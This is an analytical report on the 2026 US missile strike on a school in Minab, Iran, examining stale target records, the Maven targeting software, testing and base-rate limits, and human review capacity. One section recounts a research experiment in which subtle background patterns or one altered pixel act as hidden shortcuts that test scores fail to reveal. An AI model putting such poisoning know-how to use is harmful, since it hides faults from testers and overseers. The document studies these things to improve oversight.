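MARS, the planned replacement, automates more of the work and uses machine learning, but it is years behind schedule. Finishing it sooner probably would not have been enough. CNN's sources said that both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, as 袁 relays. The newer database could therefore show that its information was old, but someone still had to update it. A better database also would not help if analysts kept recording their observations elsewhere.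 In a revised targeting document from April 2026, unpublished but seen by Bloomberg, the Pentagon concedes that it has found no single solution for its many separate systems. It tells staffs to share standardised target intelligence and not to rely on local databases.

### From the warnings to the strike

Shortly before the war and for weeks after it began, senior Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly, according to three people in a CNN account cited by 袁. Central Command and the intelligence analysts had too little time to update every entry, so they began with "high-tier" targets, meaning missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats to US forces. Many "low-tier" entries, including the one for the Minab site, were still out of date on 28 February.

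*US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) relays CNN's finding that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto the strike list anyway. Two of CNN's sources said commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to the network's July follow-up, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen).

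The strikes on Iran began at about 9.45 local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later, Amnesty International reports. Teachers had heard the news from Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children. A Minab resident told the Associated Press that one father collected his son, headed to the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. A cruise missile can fly to set coordinates without anyone first looking at the site. Central Command officers had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to *New York Times* findings summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026).

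The evidence that the missile was American is strong. The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The number of missiles is less certain. Erfan counts two on the school and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, counts three on the compound. The Associated Press identified at least five damaged buildings in satellite images but could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself.

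The best casualty figures come from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths and spent months matching names to victims. It identified 157 dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. It estimates that 157 to 168 people died in all and 95 to 111 were injured. Iranian figures are higher. Cohen cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults killed, but the Associated Press gives 168 as state media's total, and Iranian authorities told *The New York Times* that at least 175 people had died. Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, so outsiders have had little chance to check the official count.

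### How far bad data explains it

Every account that draws on officials agrees that the record was wrong and that the error led to the strike. A correct entry would very probably have prevented it, since military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the site from the list if they had identified it as a school. This supports those who blame old records more than new software. Armed forces can also make this kind of mistake without a system like Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 on misidentified people that killed ten.

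But "bad data" is a misleading description, because the Defense Department had the right information in the analyst's note for about seven years. The person the analyst told could have pursued it. Each later reviewer could have found the school by opening the other tool, ordering a recent photograph and comparing it with an old one, or searching the web. The error was hidden only from people who looked at nothing but the official entry, and the targeting process directed them to that entry.

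The public reports do not show what the later reviews involved. If a reviewer only confirmed that the entry was complete and the coordinates fell on the right building, the reviewer could not have found the school. If the reviewer looked at current imagery and still passed the site, the weakness was in training or attention. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, favours an explanation of the second sort. According to The Decoder, he told Bloomberg that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do it.

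No public account suggests that an enemy tampered with the entry. But the false label survived repeated reviews, so a planted one would probably have lasted just as long.

### Whether the software should have shown the conflict

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut hours of staff work on target lists to minutes. They also said that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not, according to Erfan's summary.

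Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may well describe accurately what the company had agreed to build. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a similar judgement from former officials, who said the AI systems in the war had largely performed their tasks as programmed, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. But software that performs as programmed can still lack a check that its users assume it makes.

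A screen with no warning on it can mislead its user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one target entry in five is out of date. If a tool catches eight in ten of these and never flags a current one, about one in 21 of the entries it passes will still be out of date. Without that check, the figure stays at one in five. The user sees the same clean screen in both cases. To tell them apart, the staff at Central Command would have had to learn from the seller or a programme office which checks Maven ran, because the output doesn't show this.

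It is also unclear what Maven had to work with. Three possibilities remain open:

- Maven had no access to the 2019 note or to the warnings in MIDB and MARS, so it had no conflict to show.
- It had access to some of this material but did not compare it with the entry or pass the warnings on to the people who were building strikes.
- It displayed a warning, and users overlooked or dismissed it.

Judging by Bloomberg's sources, the last is unlikely for Minab, at least if the staff who expected a flag were looking in the right place. Any repair depends on which of the other two happened, because better comparison software won't help if the note sits in a tool it can't reach.

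The military had software that could have compared old and new pictures of the site. According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers would normally look over a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would commonly send the site for computer-vision analysis, which can compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether anyone requested this for Minab. Under that practice, a reviewer had to suspect a change before asking for the tool that finds changes, and someone with an old photograph and a matching label had little reason to suspect one.

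After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report, from September, describes dozens of changes by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and the company. Maven can now help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has added more open-source intelligence, of a kind that might have included the school's website, and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

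These changes show that the missing check was feasible, and how quickly they arrived suggests that it was not especially hard to build. They don't show that Palantir had earlier promised it. No public information indicates how many outdated entries the check catches, how many it misses, or how many false alarms it raises for staff to clear. Maven also still cannot correct the official database. Unless a person updates MIDB or MARS with each finding, the next planner who uses the record through another program will get the old classification.

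Much of the early argument about AI and Minab concerned Claude, the language model then inside Maven, and accounts of its role conflict. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes a narrower job, scanning and summarising documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the targets. These accounts may differ partly in wording, since a model that summarises the files on a thousand sites has, in a loose sense, helped to suggest them. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI had identified the school as a target, and the public still has no full answer. On the evidence so far,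 the site was on an American target list long before Claude existed, so the model is unlikely to have originated the error. Nobody outside the investigation can say whether Claude summarised the Minab file or, if it did, whether it left anything out.

### Pace, priorities and staff

The commanders who approved the list could not see the school on it. If CNN's sources are right, they had a warning that the Iranian entries as a group were old. Such a warning is little help in picking out one bad target, because it applies equally to the sound ones. But a commander who receives it knows that the list as a whole needs work, and can check it, postpone the unchecked parts, or accept the risk.

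Checking the targets for schools would have been a large job but perhaps feasible. The North Korean refresh took more than a year because analysts were rebuilding entries with new intelligence, and ruling out a school is a smaller task. If an analyst needed 20 minutes, which is a guess, to compare an entry with a recent photograph and a commercial map, a thousand targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour day for 42 people. Some sites would take far longer, but Minab probably wouldn't have, because images from 2018 onwards showed a playground.

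Postponing the strike might have been even easier. The command had ranked these sites as less urgent threats when it decided which sites' records to update, and a naval base would still have been there a week later. But the Iranian navy was a declared priority of the war, and commanders may have feared that crews and equipment would leave the base once the bombing started. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including at least one whose record was marked in their databases as needing an update. Human Rights Watch considers the use of outdated data a failure to take the precautions that the laws of war require.

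US doctrine provided one more formal opportunity to check the target through vetting, an optional review of the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it remains unclear whether it ran this check.

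The Pentagon had also cut the teams that worked with commanders on target planning and made sure that targets were really military. Congress had directed the department in a 2019 law to reduce civilian casualties after a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the department later set up the teams. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut them by 90 per cent, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). That left fewer than 20 people across the department, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, which adds that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. TribLIVE reports that a Central Command spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that the command had only one person on the work but gave no other number.

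Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the office's work updating the no-strike lists. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

The wrong entry also survived the years before the cuts, which weakens the staffing explanation. The centre opened after Congress ordered it in late 2022, and for more than two years its staff did not find the school. Bryant conceded that the no-strike list was already well known to be out of date. A full team might still have made the difference in February 2026, because its members would have looked at the sites planners were about to hit, a far shorter list than every protected building in the world. But with a thousand targets, a team of ten would have had a hundred each to examine,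 and would have needed either time or software that put the doubtful ones first.

Pace and staffing therefore seem to explain why nobody caught the error in February better than they explain why it was there. The software's role is the hardest to establish. To show that reliance on Maven made things worse, one would want evidence that people skipped a check because they believed the system had done it. The expectation that Bloomberg's sources describe points that way and would fit the research on automation bias. But these unnamed officials attribute it only to "some" personnel, and they are describing a report that nobody outside the government has been able to read.

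### The investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed by DeCamp (2026) in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. US forces normally assess a strike in three stages. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two, which establish basic facts such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered this stage as of early July, which they called unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official responded that a separate investigation had replaced it because the case needed someone independent of Central Command and every agency involved in the strike.

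Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, assigned that investigation to an Air Force general from outside the command, who submitted findings in April. The findings then stayed with Central Command for review. The US official told CNN that the delay came from a need to look further, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CNN's other sources said the command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved and let only a handful of officers see them. If so, officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn directly from their colleagues' accounts. Some lessons evidently did get through, since Maven and the refresh rules changed.

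*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress were also still calling for the findings in July, and that about two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Trump told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that there could be "a conclusive report". After the 2021 Kabul strike, by contrast, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

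On 15 October Bloomberg reported that top officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since. The report may show whether the system could access the 2019 note and what the last person to review the Minab entry had on the screen, the two facts that would do most to settle the argument over Maven.

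## Whether a command can tell that a system performs as tested

At Minab the record was wrong before any software used it. A command also needs to know how often the software itself is wrong, and often all it has is a count of the mistakes the system made in a test on examples with known answers. How well that test predicts the system's error rate in a war depends on how closely the war resembles the examples, and a command can confirm the prediction only by checking the system's outputs once the war has begun.

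### The same detector in different terrain

Published accuracy figures for Maven's vision models vary with the setting. In one set of tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Snow, dense foliage and decoys all hinder it. In deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can quickly change the landscape, its accuracy can drop below 30 per cent, according to US officials whose remarks to Bloomberg appear in Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. The accuracy of the first generation of models could fall below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's article.

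Newer models are probably better, but the variation in performance matters more to a commander than the average. A staff that knew only the 60 per cent figure would trust the system too much in western Iraq.

Distribution shift can cause a drop like this even if nobody changes the model. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. They also recall that models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators can't always see that a model is getting worse. A vision model trained without images of snow still has to assign one of its existing labels to a snowy scene, and it may display a high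 confidence score.

The Pentagon usually measures a technology's maturity by its readiness level, from 1 for an observed principle to 9 for a system proven in operations. This scale was not designed to catch models that fail on inputs unlike their training data. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and still fail in this way. One demonstration of a mechanical part is quite informative because the part tends to fail in predictable and repeatable ways, but a target-recognition model might do very well in clear weather and badly in fog.

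Browne and Bailey, who work at the US Air Force and the National Intelligence University, propose adding a rating for a model's training data. A drone model trained only on summer images would get a low rating for winter operations until someone collected winter images. From the rating, a commander would know that nobody had shown the model could find vehicles in snow, though the rating wouldn't make the model better at finding them. They concede that some military data is scarce or expensive to produce, and that no data set can cover every situation.

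There is less evidence for software that forecasts or ranks courses of action. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated. USD(R&E)'s *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing, also acknowledges that the methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging.

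### When real targets are rare

A detector can perform exactly as it did in testing and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it raises an alarm for 95 of every 100 real targets (95 per cent sensitivity) and stays silent for 95 of every 100 harmless objects (95 per cent specificity). The table shows the results for 10,000 scanned candidates.

| Real targets among 10,000 candidates | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
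|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 200 (one in 50) | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 10 (one in 1,000) | 9 or 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The detector is identical in all three rows. When targets are rare, there are so many harmless objects that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the targets do. In terms of odds, an alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19:

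odds after an alarm = odds before × 19

Even odds become 19 to 1. Odds of 1 to 49 become 19 to 49, which is 28 per cent.

Overall accuracy, the figure most likely to appear in a brochure, does not reveal the problem because it is 95 per cent in every row. A program that labelled every object harmless would be 98 per cent accurate in the second row but would never find a target. For 95 per cent of its alarms in that row to be correct, the detector would have to raise a false alarm for about one harmless object in 1,000 instead of one in 20.

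Confidence scores can be wrong for the same reason. If developers calibrated this detector on a collection in which half the images showed launchers, the screen could display 95 per cent confidence beside an alarm that has a 28 per cent chance of being right. Developers can correct for this if they know how common targets are in the area, but in a new war they would have to guess.

Maven's early record looks like the second row. Its detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book. This error rate doesn't show that anybody misreported a test, because a detector with excellent scores would produce it over open country where few vehicles belong to the enemy. A detector with this error rate can still be useful. In the second row, staff would have 680 alarms to check instead of 10,000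 objects, and those alarms would include 190 of the 200 targets. That would save staff a great deal of work as long as they treated an alarm as a reason to look, but they would be badly misled if they treated it as an identification.

### Tests that share the training data's flaws

Developers often take one collection of images, set some aside at random as a test set and train the model on the rest. Because the model never sees the test images during training, it cannot memorise the answers. But both sets come from the same collection, so any quirk of that collection is in both.

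Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, measured how much such a quirk can hide. They used a public collection of radar images of military ground vehicles, each with the vehicle in the centre and clutter around it. They took eight vehicle types, shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, trained on 6,626 of them and tested on the other 2,840. The model was a tensor network, which uses mathematics from quantum physics and is an alternative to the usual neural network. It classified 99.05 per cent of the test images correctly when trained on the original images.

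They then corrupted the background of every image with a faint speckle pattern, using a different pattern for each vehicle type and leaving the vehicles unchanged. A person can barely see the difference. A model trained on these images could identify a vehicle type from the speckle without looking at the vehicle. On 2,840 test images with the same speckle, it scored 99.86 per cent (about 4 mistakes), better than the clean model. On the original versions of those images, it scored 82.18 per cent (about 506 mistakes).

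Changing a single background pixel also harmed the model. When that pixel's brightness depended on the vehicle type, the model scored 99.3 per cent on similarly altered images but 92.68 per cent on clean ones. Scharf and colleagues note that testing could not reveal the problem without clean data. A buyer who received the model and the test images from the same supplier would have seen an excellent score and had no reason to investigate further.

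The experiment is an extreme case, because the researchers altered every image in the collection, which few attackers could do. They also tested only tensor networks, so the size of the drop may be different for the neural networks that most vision systems use. But the same kind of fault can occur without an attacker. Scharf and colleagues say a common pitfall with this collection is that models learn the background, which might be different in real use.

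The researchers did find the fault another way. In a tensor network, they could calculate how much each pixel contributes to the classification from the model alone, without test images. The clean model relied mostly on the centre of the picture. In the model trained with one altered pixel, that pixel contributed far more than any other. The researchers could recognise this as a fault because they knew where the vehicles were, and so knew that a pixel in the corner shouldn't matter. A simpler precaution is for the buyer to photograph vehicles at another place and time and withhold those images from the developer.

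### How many outputs someone has to check

Once a system is in use, a command could check a sample of its outputs. How large the sample must be depends on how low an error rate the command wants to establish. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. This falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495

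A command needs about 300 verified outputs without an error to be 95 per cent confident that a system's error rate is below 1 per cent. If one of the outputs is wrong, the number rises to about 470. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 outputs without an error.

Everyday experience falls well short of this. An analyst who has seen 50 correct identifications in a row will probably trust the system, but a run of 50 rules out only error rates above about 6 per cent. This is a problem for Wood's idea that handlers learn how a system behaves by working with it. They may well learn its common mistakes, but they won't see enough cases to learn much about the rare ones.

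The arithmetic also holds only if the command draws its sample at random from the conditions it cares about. Three hundred frames of the same lorry are closer to one observation than to 300. A command that wants separate assurance for desert, forest and snow, by day and by night, needs 300 outputs for each of the six combinations, or 1,800 in total. Checking for missed targets takes more, because the sample must contain 300 real targets. If one candidate in 50 is a target, somebody has to establish whether each of 15,000 candidates is a target to find that many.

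Checking a sample of the system's outputs would take much longer than collecting one. Maven can make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to the geospatial agency's former director Frank Whitworth, quoted by Newswav, so it could produce 300 in 18 minutes. Drawing 300 at random from the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would also be quick. A sample that size would almost certainly reveal a failure rate of one in 20, but only after someone had found out what was really in each building.

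Language models are harder to score. A grader who knows the answer can mark "launcher" right or wrong, but to check a summary the grader has to read all the source material, including what the summary left out. It also has to be clear which task a score covers. Probasco and colleagues describe products marketed as something like an all-purpose "battle buddy", which can identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. A low error rate on one of these tasks is little evidence of a low error rate on another, and they expect operators to use such a system for tasks that nobody has tested.

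Browne and Bailey would refuse to certify a language model that fabricated information in 10 per cent of its outputs during trials. They say the rate can fall to 0.1 per cent when a model looks facts up in stored documents. These numbers illustrate how their framework would work, and neither comes from a trial on military tasks. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an error rate for any of the language models in Maven.

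CSET recommends that units using decision-support systems be certified regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. Someone would then at least be collecting a sample of the system's results, but it would still be unclear who knows the right answers to check them against.

### Finding out what a strike hit

In a test, somebody already knows what is in each picture, and testers call these right answers ground truth. During a war, the evidence needed to establish ground truth is usually in territory that the attacker doesn't control, and a strike destroys part of that evidence. The attacker also learns mostly about the places it hit. If a detector misses a launcher, nobody checks the site and records the mistake unless the launcher fires.

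The attacker's own records may not show whether a system performs as tested either. In 2019, US Africa Command maintained that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* reported that Amnesty International alleged the same day that five of those strikes had killed 14 civilians and injured eight. A targeting system would have had a perfect result if scored against the command's records, but at least five failures if scored against Amnesty's findings. The Intercept (2019) reported that the military had not explained what made someone "associated" with the armed group al-Shabaab. The military had classed one of the dead as a terrorist although that person apparently had no such association.

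Corrections can come too late to help judge the software, which may have changed by then. In August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Africa Command has acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026, but in 2025 it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm with outsiders, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026).

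A system's output can be correct without answering the question a commander needs answered. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi's account draws on Manson's book and NPR's interviews with a survivor named Barakat. Barakat said that he and two friends were going home from work at an olive press. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

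In a test of vehicle detection, this would count as a success, because the software found a vehicle that people had missed. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was in judging what the vehicle was doing there, which the detector could not determine. A score for finding vehicles does not measure how often they are legitimate targets, so it would not have gone down after Barisha.

### Somalia before and after Maven

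If nobody can score individual outputs, one alternative is to compare outcomes before and after a system arrives. Shabibi did this for Somalia with Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. Maven reached the country in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase, where US special forces were stationed. Somalia was in some ways a favourable place for the software, because developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, according to *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of Shabibi's article that Airwars published. It was also a permissive place to experiment, and Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

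The analysis compares the two years before that December with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, while the minimum number of deaths per strike rose by a factor of 1.3, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but if the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

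Maven could have caused the increase in strikes, which Shabibi notes fits the project's aims of finding more targets and acting on them faster. If so, the software could have led to more civilian deaths without being any less accurate than the analysts it helped. But other things also changed. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors.

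The new rules came nine months before Maven, so they cover more than a third of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. A simple comparison of the two periods therefore can't separate the rules' effect from Maven's.

It is also unclear how much the forces in Somalia used Maven. The special operators there at first found it useless and disconnected it. Manson, citing Kraus, writes that "it may as well have been in a closet". They later found that it could sometimes help. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But Maven was disconnected for some unknown part of the "after" period, so it can't have influenced strikes during that time.

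Shabibi accepts most of these limits and writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role, since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Still, the figures contain no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. That is a reason not to present the reduction as an established fact, but it doesn't show that Maven increased the harm. In reply, a Palantir spokesperson called the technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war.

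The Pentagon could test that claim much better than outsiders can, by comparing strikes that relied on a Maven detection with strikes that did not, in the same region and under the same rules. It would need a record of which strikes were which, and one case from Iraq raises doubts about whether that record exists. On 2 February 2024, a US airstrike there killed a student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify that night's targets, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about the strike, a command spokesperson replied that an investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". Both statements could be true if Maven helped only with other targets that night.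 Otherwise, investigators could not tell from the file that the software was used.

### Independent testing

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether systems work in realistic conditions, separately from the services that buy them. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the office oversaw 173 systems in September 2025. During that fiscal year it assessed the testing behind 26 system evaluations and judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Ten of its 28 reports on individual systems lacked enough data for a full assessment. It could judge the operational effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them effective. In the previous nine years it found 89 of 167 effective, or 53 per cent.

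Most of these systems are aircraft, missiles, ships and vehicles, so the results are not direct evidence about AI. But the reasons for inadequate testing would also apply to a decision-support system. They include testing a version unlike the one in the field, giving units equipment before any operational test, and collecting too little data for rigorous analysis. When DOT&E approved test plans, it often attached conditions, including one about poor coverage of arctic and tropical environments.

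The annual report is the best-known public source of independent test results. It has chapters on the Army's command-post software and the Air Force's battle-management system but none on Maven, so it has no figure for the system that helped choose thousands of targets in Iran. Maven may still have been tested, since the geospatial agency and the military services run their own tests and some results are classified.

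DOT&E also has far fewer people than before. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). He projected in his memo that this would save $300 million a year and make the force more efficient. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" that the office can provide, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

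GAO also reported a concern, raised by some of the office's staff, that the services could avoid certain operational tests by using a faster acquisition route known as the middle tier. In August 2026, a letter to Hegseth released by Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had still not provided any analysis to justify the reorganisation.

The annual report acknowledges some of the gaps. Its chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more expertise in software integration and data analysis, so that testers can gather enough data to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. DOT&E also plans to study what expertise the Pentagon's test workforce lacks after the cuts.

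## Whether human reviewers catch errors the system does not show

Testing leaves an unknown number of errors in a targeting system, and armed forces rely on people to catch them. In March 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command promised that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Global Security Review describes several layers of protection: analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the strike, and a commander gives final approval.

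Critics doubt that these layers can keep up with the software. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None came from the Pentagon or a company that sells the software, so nobody there could say how often reviewers in Iran had stopped a bad target. In June, more than 200 civil society groups and advocates had warned that a "human in the loop" could end up "rubber-stamping" killing, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns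 AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026).

### What a reviewer needs

A review is independent only if the reviewer could realistically reach a different answer from the system. The reviewer needs time, access to the underlying sources, expertise, and the authority to refuse, and having three of the four may not be enough. A reviewer with an hour but only a summary can't see what the summary left out, and one with the original radar image would gain little without knowing how to read it.

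Sources become harder for a reviewer to access as a system draws on more of them. In *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that people who double-check a language model can catch every mistake, especially when the model relies on thousands of pieces of data. A reviewer can follow up a handful of those sources, but the software usually determines which ones appear first.

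CSET recommends that people who use these systems in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role. The idea would be familiar to an air force, because pilots already need a qualification for each type of aircraft they fly.

Rules can give officers the authority to refuse a target, but their superiors influence whether they use it. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the way officers are evaluated decide whether a unit treats judgement as a duty or as "friction to be minimized". An officer whose superiors count targets per day has a reason to let a doubtful one through. An opinion piece in the Star-Telegram notes that the Pentagon dismissed its top military lawyers months before the Iran war. Their successors had the same formal powers but may have felt less free to use them.

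Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress in June to require that a human approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". How much time is enough depends on what the reviewer has to look up, but it's possible to calculate how much time they have.

### The time budget

Suppose a review line is one person, or one team, working through targets one at a time around the clock. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

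seconds per target = 86,400 × number of review lines ÷ number of targets

With 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the opening pace in Iran, one line of review has 86 seconds per target, enough for a reviewer to read a summary and look at one picture. With ten lines, each reviewer would have about 14 minutes per target and could also open a recent satellite image, check a commercial map and look up the date of the record's last update.

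Running ten lines around the clock takes 20 people on 12-hour shifts. The Star-Telegram article gives the staff behind the first thousand targets as roughly 20. The Army targeting cell in the earlier exercises was the same size, and the number may come from there. If the figure is right, spending 14 minutes on each target would have filled every staff member's shift.

If one commander must approve every target, adding analysts doesn't give the commander more time for each one. The commander would have 86 seconds per target without sleeping, or 43 seconds on a 12-hour shift. In practice, commanders delegate approvals, and they approve many fixed targets before a war begins. But a commander who approves a list of 200 targets in one meeting is relying on the analysts' review rather than adding another.

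An average also hides the difficult cases. Suppose nine targets in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes two hours because someone has to call another agency. The average is then 16.5 minutes, so 1,000 targets take 275 hours. Ten lines supply 240 hours a day, which would leave about 130 targets waiting at the end of the day. Staff who had to clear the list anyway would probably cut short the two-hour cases, which are the most likely to contain an error.

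### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Critics usually expect reviewers to defer to the machine. The two most recent experiments with military participants found less deference than that.

The newer study is *Black Box Warfare* (July 2026). The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes. Some participants got information from human intelligence officers and others from the software. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from officers, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias. The preference for human officers disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

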